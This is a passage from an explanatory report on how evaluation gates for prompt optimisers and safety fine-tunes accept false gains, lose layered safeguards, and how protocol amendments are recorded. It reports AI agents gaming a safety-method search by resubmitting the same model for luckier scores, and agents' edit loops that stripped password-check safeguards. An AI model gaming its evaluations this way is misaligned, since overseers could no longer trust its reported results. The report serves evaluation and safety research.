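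Two widely used prompt optimisers had the same problem. GEPA rewrites an instruction after examining its failures and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, the measured gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77 the measured gain was 18.8 points and the real gain 1.2, and on GSM8K the measured gain was 6.2 points for an instruction that was actually 0.9 points worse. With 256 items, the measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points. But the larger set didn't lead GEPA to better instructions, partly because each evaluation used more of the budget and left less for searching. In a longer comparison, GEPA examined about 91 versions with 16 items and only 9 with 256.

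MIPROv2 selects from a fixed pool of proposed instructions, so a larger validation set doesn't reduce the number of candidates. On TREC, its real gain rose from 5.8 points with 16 validation items to 11.4 with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, it returned instructions that were 1.6 points worse than the original, although their validation scores showed a 5-point gain.

A team can correct the reported gain without changing its acceptance rule. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 items that the system had never used for selection. With 16-item selection sets, this removed the average bias of 10.8 points and cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The check took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average real gain in those runs, so a team that expects a gain of a few points would need several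 hundred unused items.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate correction, SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. After a search ends, SIREN repeatedly splits a separate set of items in half, using one half to weight the shortlisted prompts and the other to score them. It then averages the results and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the selection. On mathematics and law questions with eleven models, the winning prompt's ordinary score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value. Using that score led to the wrong conclusion about whether the tuned prompt beat the default in 67 of 176 comparisons, compared with 9 for SIREN.

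Those figures probably exaggerate the winner's curse, because the reference value comes from SIREN's own weighting. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, the weights are nearly equal, so the reference is close to the average of all the shortlisted prompts. For Yi-1.5, the best mathematics prompt scored 21.4%, and choosing on one half and scoring on the other gave 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as errors because their reference was 19.3%, but a team that deployed the best prompt would apparently have gained over the default, which scored 19.6%. Averaged over ten splits, choosing and scoring on separate halves gave results only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's ordinary score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules have different targets and analyse each against its own.

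### Why PACE looked more favourable

In ZayxShawn's experiments, PACE accepted almost no false improvements, and the usual rule made the smallest model 4.9 points less accurate. Hu and Tang also found that a stricter rule kept fewer harmful changes. In their runs with 16 items, 19 of the 69 changes that the simple rule kept were harmful on the 600 held-out items, and none of the three that McNemar's test kept were. The two studies disagree about how those errors affected the final model.

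The planted improvement in ZayxShawn's main experiment was large enough for even a strict test to detect. In Hu and Tang's TREC runs, the Qwen2.5 models made only 38% to 54% of their final gain in the first round, and the rest came in smaller steps that a strict rule was more likely to reject. ZayxShawn's other experiment planted no improvement, so a strict rule could reject nearly everything without losing much.

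The damage from the usual rule may also vary. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in three exploratory runs on Banking77, but it didn't recur in the eight registered runs. Their whole-run comparison didn't include PACE's betting rule, so it doesn't test PACE directly. But that rule requires at least eight more wins than losses to accept a candidate, so with 16 items it would probably have accepted even fewer changes than McNemar's test.

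### From prompts to weights

All these systems edited instructions and left the model's weights unchanged. The winner's curse should also affect fine-tunes, because it comes from choosing among noisy scores. Hu and Tang checked answers with fixed scoring rules, so the effect may be larger when a language model judges the answers.

The finding that strict rules don't improve the final model is less certain to apply to safety fine-tunes. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the instruction they would have replaced, and there is no comparable figure for safety fine-tunes. Accuracy also counts every error equally, whereas a safety team may prefer losing several small improvements to releasing one harmful model.

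*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant to deciding whether to keep a fine-tune. It tested Qwen3-8B with LoRA adapters trained on the model's own solutions to mathematics problems, and put an untrained copy through the same tests. The untrained copy answered 200 problems twice at temperature zero, and appeared to learn 6 and forget 9 between the two runs. A gate based on one answer per problem would have treated this noise as change. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 answers reduced the apparent changes to one forgotten problem.

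The training seed also affected whether one method appeared to help or hurt accuracy. Three runs of the method with different seeds changed accuracy on a fixed set of 175 problems by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the training had weakened refusals. The refusal rate seemed to fall by 10 points in a 10-prompt test, but a 50-prompt test didn't confirm the drop. Three repetitions of the test measured falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point fall was statistically significant. A team that ran the test once could have rejected the adapter because of an unlucky result. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, which is too imprecise for a gate with a three-point margin.

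A team can check its own gate in a similar way by repeatedly testing the incumbent against itself, since any gain the gate accepts must then be false. Estimating how often this happens takes more than one repetition. For one of their statistics, Xu and colleagues needed nine independent evaluations of the untrained model before the estimated false-positive rate settled to within two points.

### A large search with real safety fine-tunes

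In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents search for safety training methods. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed 1,601 methods for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU to improve a small open model. Five agents worked on a problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's scores.

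Chen and colleagues tested each method on three to five safety benchmarks and calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed on each. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so failing to improve on any one benchmark reduced the combined score to zero. They also rejected a method if its 95% interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the original model's. This check is lenient because a model can lose some ability and still have an overlapping interval.

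The best score for each problem was the highest of roughly 150, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upward. They therefore used two further tests, the first of which was a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. On all ten problems, the method with the best search score also beat the untrained model on this benchmark. They then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so the benchmark became part of the selection. The second test, Petri, played no part in the selection. It is an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison, and the held-out gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

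This is good evidence that a permissive search can find real improvements if a fresh test follows it. It doesn't show that a stricter search would have done worse, because Chen and colleagues didn't run one.

Some agents also deliberately exploited the winner's curse. Of the 39 methods flagged for cheating, 26 were resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a higher score, and one of these reached the top three for its problem. A team can prevent this by storing the first score for each set of weights, or by averaging all the scores.

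In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But this time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the audit was no longer independent of the selection process and the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

### Losing safeguards one decision at a time

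A series of gates can also weaken protection even when each accepted gain is real. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents whose instructions contained several overlapping safeguards. In one environment, an agent's notes included another user's password. The instructions labelled each note with its owner and required the agent to check the password against the user's own, check the account after logging in, and act only for that user.

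If two of these safeguards each prevent misuse alone, removing one causes almost no visible harm because the other still works, and this is what So and colleagues call a *masked* deletion. They measured harm for all 16 combinations of the four safeguards and counted an agent as protected if it did harm in at most 5% of risky tasks. The *margin* is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would leave the agent unprotected. In the password environment, the margin started at 2.

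They ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of them, each round proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard. The gate then compared the old and new instructions, usually on 40 tasks, about four of which were risky. Deletions that left the agent protected added new harm in 1.6% of risky tasks, while the other deletions added it in 42.2%. A test with four risky tasks would detect new harm occurring at the 1.6% rate only about 6% of the time.

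The table covers six loops per rule in the password environment. All of them used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The last column shows how often a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused passwords when given the final instructions.

| Rule for accepting an edit | Unprotected loops | Average final margin | Misuse by the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Solves more tasks, with no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
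| Solves more tasks and passes a 120-run harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Solves more tasks and stays protected with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significant gain in a paired test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The strict paired test worked best here because deleting a safeguard barely affected task success. Nearly every apparent gain was noise, and the test rejected it.

The paired test worked less well when the safeguards made tasks harder to finish. In a second environment, an agent had three steps to clear old files from a simulated computer service, and the safeguards used up some of those steps. DeepSeek completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Removing safeguards therefore brought real gains, so the test accepted many removals, and 7 of 12 loops ended up unprotected.

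A larger test could make the loss of protection worse. When one safeguard reduced task success by 15 points, gates with 20 tasks kept all six loops protected, while gates with 40 tasks left all six unprotected. The larger test was better at detecting that the agent completed more tasks without the safeguard, but the score didn't include the loss of backup protection.

So and colleagues planted most of the deletions, so these figures don't show how often safeguards disappear in practice. The harm after switching models was also much smaller with two stronger models. The main results come from only two environments, and in several others the strong models avoided the harm even without written safeguards. Of the 177 predictions the team registered, 113 held and 49 failed.

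They also tested two remedies. The first was to prevent the system from editing the safety text, which they did in four loops. With the final instructions from those loops, the weaker model misused passwords in only 1.9% of runs, though one loop still added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks. The second was the fourth rule in the table, which tests the agent with each safeguard removed in turn. It kept every loop protected in the second environment too, but the safeguards it preserved lowered task success by 35 points.

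A fine-tune doesn't delete written rules, so these experiments don't measure the same risk in model weights. But a company may run its model behind a filter that blocks harmful answers. If the gate tests only the two together, a candidate with weaker refusals can pass because the filter blocks its harmful answers. Testing the candidate without the filter would show that its refusals are weaker.

A model can also get gradually worse under a gate that compares each candidate only with the one before it. Suppose the gate allows over-refusal to rise by 3 percentage points, and five candidates in a row each raise it by 1.5. With a large enough test, all five could pass, and over-refusal would go from 5% to 12.5%. The team can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with a fixed earlier version and limiting the total rise.

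## How a protocol may be changed after it has been fixed

A team may have good reason to change its protocol. The team may need to compare every candidate with a fixed earlier version, the company that hosts the judge may withdraw it halfway through a test, or someone may find that a "harmless" prompt in the frozen file asks for something dangerous. Keeping the original protocol in these cases would give a worse answer or none.

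But a team can also use an amendment to rescue a candidate that failed, and the written reason may look equally good whether or not that was the aim. Readers therefore need to know when the team made the change and what it had seen by then.

### What the team knew at the time

In the invented example, the protocol allows over-refusal to rise by at most 3 points. The candidate fails because the upper bound on its rise is 4.6 points. The team now wants a margin of 5 points.

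Suppose the team has a decent argument for allowing a larger rise in over-refusal. It will accept ten wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented, and it expects the fine-tune to cut harmful compliance by 5 points. If users send r harmless but sensitive prompts for every harmful one, the largest acceptable rise in over-refusal is 50/r points. The team had guessed that r was about 17, which gives a margin of 3 points. But r is 10 in the latest usage logs, which gives a margin of 5.

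This argument is equally sound whenever the team finds it, but a team has a motive to search the logs only when its candidate has just failed. If the team had found in the logs that r was 25, the margin would have shrunk to 2, and the team might never have mentioned it. A series of individually correct amendments can therefore still favour the candidate.

| When the team widens the margin | What it has seen | How to treat the change |
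|---|---|---|
| Before any data | No answers from the candidate | The new margin replaces the old one |
| After data, but blind to the outcome | Answers exist, but nobody knows which model refused more | Nearly as good, if the team really is blind |
| After related results | For example, over-refusal on the selection set | Report the verdict under both margins, and treat a pass under the new one as weaker evidence |
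| After the result itself | The upper bound of 4.6 points | The old verdict stands, and the new margin applies to fresh prompts |

A change made before there is any data can't depend on how the candidate did, but it still loosens the gate considerably. With the error rates in the example, a candidate that truly raised over-refusal by 3 points would pass 5% of the time with the old margin and about 47% of the time with the new one. If the logs are right, though, a 3-point rise is acceptable and the candidate should have a fair chance of passing.

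A team can easily lose its blindness even if it looks only at combined results. Suppose the two models made 50 wrongful refusals in total. If the team already knows that the incumbent refused 20 harmless prompts, it can work out that the candidate refused 30. It's safer to have someone outside the team hold the results until the team has settled the amendment.

A team can learn almost as much from related results as from the held-out result itself. If the candidate's true rise is 2.5 points and the team has measured roughly that on the selection set, it can calculate that the candidate has about an 11% chance of passing on the held-out prompts with a margin of 3, and a 63% chance with a margin of 5. The team could truthfully report that it changed the margin before opening the held-out file, but it would mislead readers if it didn't also say that it had already seen the selection-set result.

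Once the team has seen the bound of 4.6, it should keep the incumbent. If it would widen the margin to 5 to accept a bound of 4.6, it might well have widened it to 6 to accept a bound of 5.5, and then the margin would not limit which candidates pass. The team can adopt a margin of 5 for later decisions and test the same candidate again on 800 fresh prompts. It should also limit the number of retests, since each one gives a bad candidate another chance to pass.

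An amendment that can only turn a pass into a fail is safer, for the same reason as a veto.

### Ethics committees and trial registries

Clinical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, and they usually need permission to change a trial. Under American rules, they send the amended protocol to the ethics committee that approved the original. An experienced member can approve a minor change alone, but the full committee reviews a larger one. The researchers must wait for approval unless the change is needed to protect participants from an immediate hazard.

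A safety team could copy the order of these steps and the exception for emergencies. The committee, however, mainly considers whether the change is acceptable for the people in the trial, so it may approve a new outcome measure that is harmless to patients but convenient for the researchers.

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public trial registry, lets researchers edit the entry for their trial but keeps the earlier versions with their dates, so anyone can see when the main outcome changed. Registry staff check entries for completeness and obvious errors, but they don't decide whether a change was justified. The dates alone don't show what data the researchers had seen by then.

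Two reporting guidelines, both updated in 2025, cover some of the missing information. Under SPIRIT 2025, a trial protocol should include a version date and a plan for telling the relevant people about important changes. Under CONSORT 2025, the published report should describe and give reasons for important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes and analyses. Neither guideline can stop a change, so they work only if editors and readers compare the report with the protocol.

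### Editors and the FDA

Editors of registered reports have more power, because they have promised to publish a particular study and can withdraw the promise. Under the usual rules, researchers who run into an unexpected problem must contact the editor immediately, before they finish collecting data. The editor can allow a small change, such as replacing broken equipment, which the researchers then disclose in the final paper. For a substantial change, they have to withdraw the paper and submit a new plan for review. When the results arrive, reviewers check whether the researchers followed the approved plan and reported unplanned analyses in a separate section.

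This procedure would work well for the margin in the invented example. An editor who hadn't seen the results could ask for the logs and decide from them whether to approve the change. Once the results were known, the editor would probably let the team discuss a 5-point margin but not report that the candidate had passed.

The FDA goes a step further by approving some changes before anyone makes them. It regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and a manufacturer that retrains a diagnostic AI system may otherwise need a new review for each significant update. Since a change in the law in 2022, the manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

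1. The manufacturer lists the modifications it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
2. It writes a modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way updates reach users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release an update that follows the protocol without asking again. If an update misses the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer does not release it and records the failure. To change the plan itself, the manufacturer generally needs a new submission.

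In effect, the FDA approves the gate once and lets the manufacturer run it on each new candidate. The manufacturer can keep improving its model but can't loosen the criteria after a disappointing test. A safety team can borrow the idea without a regulator. Its protocol could name a second judge in case the first becomes unavailable, and require the team to rescore both models with it. It could also replace the fixed margin with the formula 50/r and specify which week of logs to calculate r from. The margin could then rise from 3 to 5, or fall to 2, without an amendment.

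A plan like this covers only the problems that its writers foresee, so it wouldn't have helped with a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### When nobody enforces the rules

Changing an outcome after seeing the data can make an ineffective treatment look effective. The protocol for Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, named two primary and six secondary outcomes. *The Rules of Retraction* (Newman, 2010) reported that the drug did no better than a placebo on any of the eight. It did better on four new measures that the researchers added after an initial analysis, but not on 15 other new measures.

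Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, examined how often leading journals let such changes through. They checked every trial published over six weeks in five journals that had endorsed CONSORT: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They compared each report with the protocol written before the trial or, if none was available, with the registry entry. Researchers could change an outcome as long as their report disclosed the change.

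| What COMPare measured in 67 trials | Average | Range across journals |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes reported correctly | 76% | 25–96% |
| Secondary outcomes reported correctly | 55% | 31–72% |
| New outcomes added without disclosure, per trial | 5.4 | 2.9–8.3 |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 87% | 67–100% |
| Correction letters that the journal published | 40% | 0–100% |

COMPare wrote to the journals about all 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could themselves compare the article with the protocol and registry entry. Editors at *Annals* published the letters but disputed the method, arguing in part that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor or wrong. The *BMJ* issued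 a correction.

The *Annals* editors had a point that a trial shouldn't keep a bad outcome measure only for consistency, but that is no reason to leave the change out of the report. The *New England Journal*'s reply is even weaker, because COMPare could find a pre-trial protocol for only 29 of the 67 trials.

The 87% figure includes trials that only added or omitted a secondary outcome, and COMPare didn't try to show how many of the discrepancies altered a trial's conclusion. The figures for primary outcomes are more worrying, and they fit other evidence. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) reviewed earlier studies in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* and found that the registered and published primary outcomes differed in nearly a third of trials.

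Psychologists have a similar record. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. Many of the deviations concerned sample size, exclusions or the statistical analysis, which registration is meant to fix in advance. In a larger comparison, *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2023), about half of the published studies left out a registered hypothesis, and more than half added an unregistered one.

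These studies had public plans. If researchers often fail to mention deviations even when anyone can check, a team that keeps its protocol in a private repository probably does no better.

### Judging a deviation

Some deviations improve a study. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, suggests judging each deviation by whether the test remains severe and whether the conclusion becomes more valid. Dropping a broken measure can make a conclusion more valid, even if choosing the replacement late makes the test somewhat less severe. Readers can then decide whether the gain in validity justifies the loss of severity.

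Lakens describes five situations in which researchers may need to deviate from a fixed protocol. The examples and responses in the table are invented to show how these situations might arise for a safety fine-tune.

| Situation | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The host withdraws the judge | Choose another judge without seeing its scores, and rescore both models |
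| Error in the plan | The protocol has "at least 3 points more over-refusal" where it means "at most" | Correct it, since only one reading makes sense |
| Missing information | The protocol doesn't cover empty answers | Report the verdict with empty answers counted each way |
| Untested assumption that fails | Many of the 400 prompts are rewordings of each other | Use a wider interval that allows for the overlap |
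| False background assumption | The judge doesn't recognise the candidate's new style of refusal | Have people label answers from both models, then confirm on fresh prompts |

Widening the margin after a failure is hard to justify by Lakens's standard, because it makes the test less severe and makes the conclusion more valid only if the new figure from the logs is better than the old guess. The team can check whether the new figure is better without passing this candidate.

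Willroth and Atherton (2024) focus more on how researchers report deviations. In *Best Laid Plans*, they propose a standard table, developed partly from a survey of 34 psychology journal editors. For each deviation, researchers quote the original plan, describe what they did, and give the type of change, the reason and the timing. They also explain how the deviation might affect how readers interpret the results.

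That last entry is the hardest to fill in honestly, because the people who made the change are also judging its effect. It helps to give numbers, since "the candidate fails if the margin is 3 points and passes if it is 5" is much more informative than "we don't think the new margin affected our conclusion".

### Records from four machine learning studies

Several recent machine learning papers include the kind of record that Willroth and Atherton recommend. Hu and Tang, who tested acceptance rules for self-improving systems, give times to the second. They last edited the plan for their main study at 15:54 and started the first run at 16:07. The header of one amendment in the plan says 16:15, which would be after the run started, but they point out that this time is a mistake.

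They wrote the analysis script only after launch. They archived it at 16:17:50, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished, and two seconds later they tried it on those 16. It crashed while saving its output, and they fixed only that bug. By this account, data existed when they wrote the script, but they hadn't yet analysed it. The times come from their own files, so outsiders have to take them on trust.

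Hu and Tang also report how their departures affected the results, so readers can see that the effects were small. For two of the hypotheses they used a simpler test than planned, which gave p-values of 0.06 and 0.19, while the planned test gave 0.054 and 0.17. They later discovered that 12 of the held-out TREC questions also appeared elsewhere in their data. Removing those questions reduced the advantage of a large selection set on TREC from 10.5 points to 10.4 for the small model and from 6.4 to 6.2 for the large one.

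In the runs that began with a competent instruction, Hu and Tang looked at the results from four planned seeds and then added four more. With the planned seeds, a larger selection set appeared to narrow the gap between reported and real accuracy on TREC, but the p-value was 0.12. The added seeds gave 0.08, and combining the two groups of seeds gave 0.010. Hu and Tang chose how to combine the groups after seeing both, so they call the combined p-values exploratory and also report each group separately.

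The researchers testing GEPA, a prompt optimiser, added a new measure of its reported gain to their plan after they had seen results from eight runs with 256 validation items, but none with 16 or 64. The late addition is less of a concern because the measure they originally planned supports the same finding.

In a study of how agents lose overlapping safeguards, So and colleagues registered 177 predictions. They froze two amendments, and their predictions about GEPA, after seeing related outcomes. Of the predictions they could score, 113 (66%) held, compared with 64% of those they had made blind. The later predictions must therefore have held somewhat more often, as one would expect if the researchers already had some idea of the answer.

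Predictions frozen late could still fail. One was that three kinds of gate would keep every agent protected, but one of the three left two agents unprotected. As So and colleagues disclose, they developed part of their explanation after an earlier prediction had failed to replicate.

In *Train After You Measure*, a small study of email sorting, Lucca (2026) faced a temptation like the one in the invented example. Lucca trained LoRA adapters on one person's labelled emails and compared them with a simple word-based classifier, having registered the prediction that the larger model would win by at least 3 points at every training size from 300 labels up. It won by 3.3 points with all 587 labels but by only 2.6 with 400. That shortfall was smaller than the 0.74 points a single test email was worth, but Lucca still reported the prediction as refuted.

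He also records a mistake. His preliminary study was supposed to use a public decision model called Tev1, but he wrongly thought its weights were unavailable and trained a general-purpose Qwen model instead. The Qwen model did worse than the simple classifier at every training size, so his main study used Tev1, and an amendment removed the option of falling back on Qwen.

Lucca committed this amendment before seeing any fine-tuning result from the main study. The preliminary study had already begun, so he had probably seen related results. The change is still easy to justify, because the substitute was unnecessary once the intended model was available.

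*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) describes a way for competing organisations to add private exceptions to a shared rule, such as a safety limit for spacecraft parts, without revealing their test data. For the first confirmatory run, the method had to be at most 2 points less accurate than each of seven alternatives. It also had to reveal at most a tenth as much information as one of them, Ditto, in each of 100 random draws.

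The method failed in one draw because the code counted only the numbers that Ditto changed, while the plan was to count the numbers it transmitted. Ditto changed nothing in that draw, so the code recorded that it had revealed nothing. O'Hare corrected the count and the method passed. He reports both verdicts and kept the original output.

The plan already defined the right count, so this change corrects the code and leaves the rule as it was. It would be even more convincing if someone had searched equally hard for mistakes that helped the method.

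O'Hare then dropped the information condition from the next plan, because he thought it would be met almost automatically once the code counted correctly. Dropping a condition soon after failing it looks suspicious, but he registered the new plan before a second run on fresh data. In the main test of that run, Ditto's bound on the information revealed was at least 63 times the method's in every draw. The old condition required only 10 times, so the method would have passed under either plan.

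He loosened a threshold in the same way. The threshold sets how strongly an organisation's records must support a change before his method makes it, and the original setting had lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the first run. He compared 16 settings on separate data, using a selection rule he had written beforehand, and tested the winner in the second run. He also calculated that, with the old threshold, the method's lead over the strongest alternative on the second run's data would have been 1.2 points instead of 2.5, which still meets the accuracy condition.

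He also reports that in a later check with 100 records per organisation, the new threshold resulted in unnecessary proposed changes 6.2% of the time, above his 5% limit. A safety team that wants a wider margin could follow the same procedure by choosing the margin on old data, testing it on fresh prompts, and reporting what the old margin would have decided.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

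Companies also amend their rules for whether to build a model at all, and these changes can matter far more than changing the margin for one fine-tune. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

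Anthropic's reasons were that its tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read a draft and told TIME that the change was understandable. But he worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. A broader criticism is that a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. If a company can remove the promise once that harm becomes clear, its competitors and the public have little reason to rely on the next one.

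Anthropic's rewrite of its policy has several features of a proper amendment. The company published the new text with a date and reasons, and its earlier policy required the board to approve changes. The 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Changing a promise openly is also better than leaving it in place and ignoring it.

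But the company made the change after more than two years of related results, including its own difficulty ruling out dangerous abilities. It also doesn't seem to have stated which of its existing or planned models the old rule would have stopped. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the company removed a rule that no longer made sense or one that was about to stop a model.

### What to write down

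A useful amendment record can be short. For the invented example, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | The largest tolerated rise in over-refusal goes from 3 points to 5 |
| Reason | Usage logs show 10 harmless but sensitive prompts for every harmful one, where the team had assumed 17 |
| Date | 14 May, with a timestamp from an outside registry |
| What the team had seen | All results for this candidate, including the upper bound of 4.6 points |
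| Approver | A reviewer outside the training team, who saw the logs but not the results |
| Verdict under the old rule | Fail |
| Verdict under the new rule | Pass |
| Action | Keep the incumbent, then test the candidate on 800 fresh prompts with the 5-point margin |

The entry on what the team had seen should cover everyone who influenced the change. If the engineer who proposed searching the logs knew the score, the amendment came after the result, even if the person who approved it had not seen the score. The entry should also mention partial information, such as scores on the selection set or a colleague's remark that the candidate "only just missed".

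If the original and amended protocols give the same verdict, readers can mostly ignore the amendment. If the verdicts differ and the team had seen the result before making the amendment, it should follow the original verdict for this candidate. If the team can't calculate the original verdict, for instance because the judge no longer exists, it should record that the original test was never completed, keep the incumbent, and run the amended test on prompts that neither model has answered.
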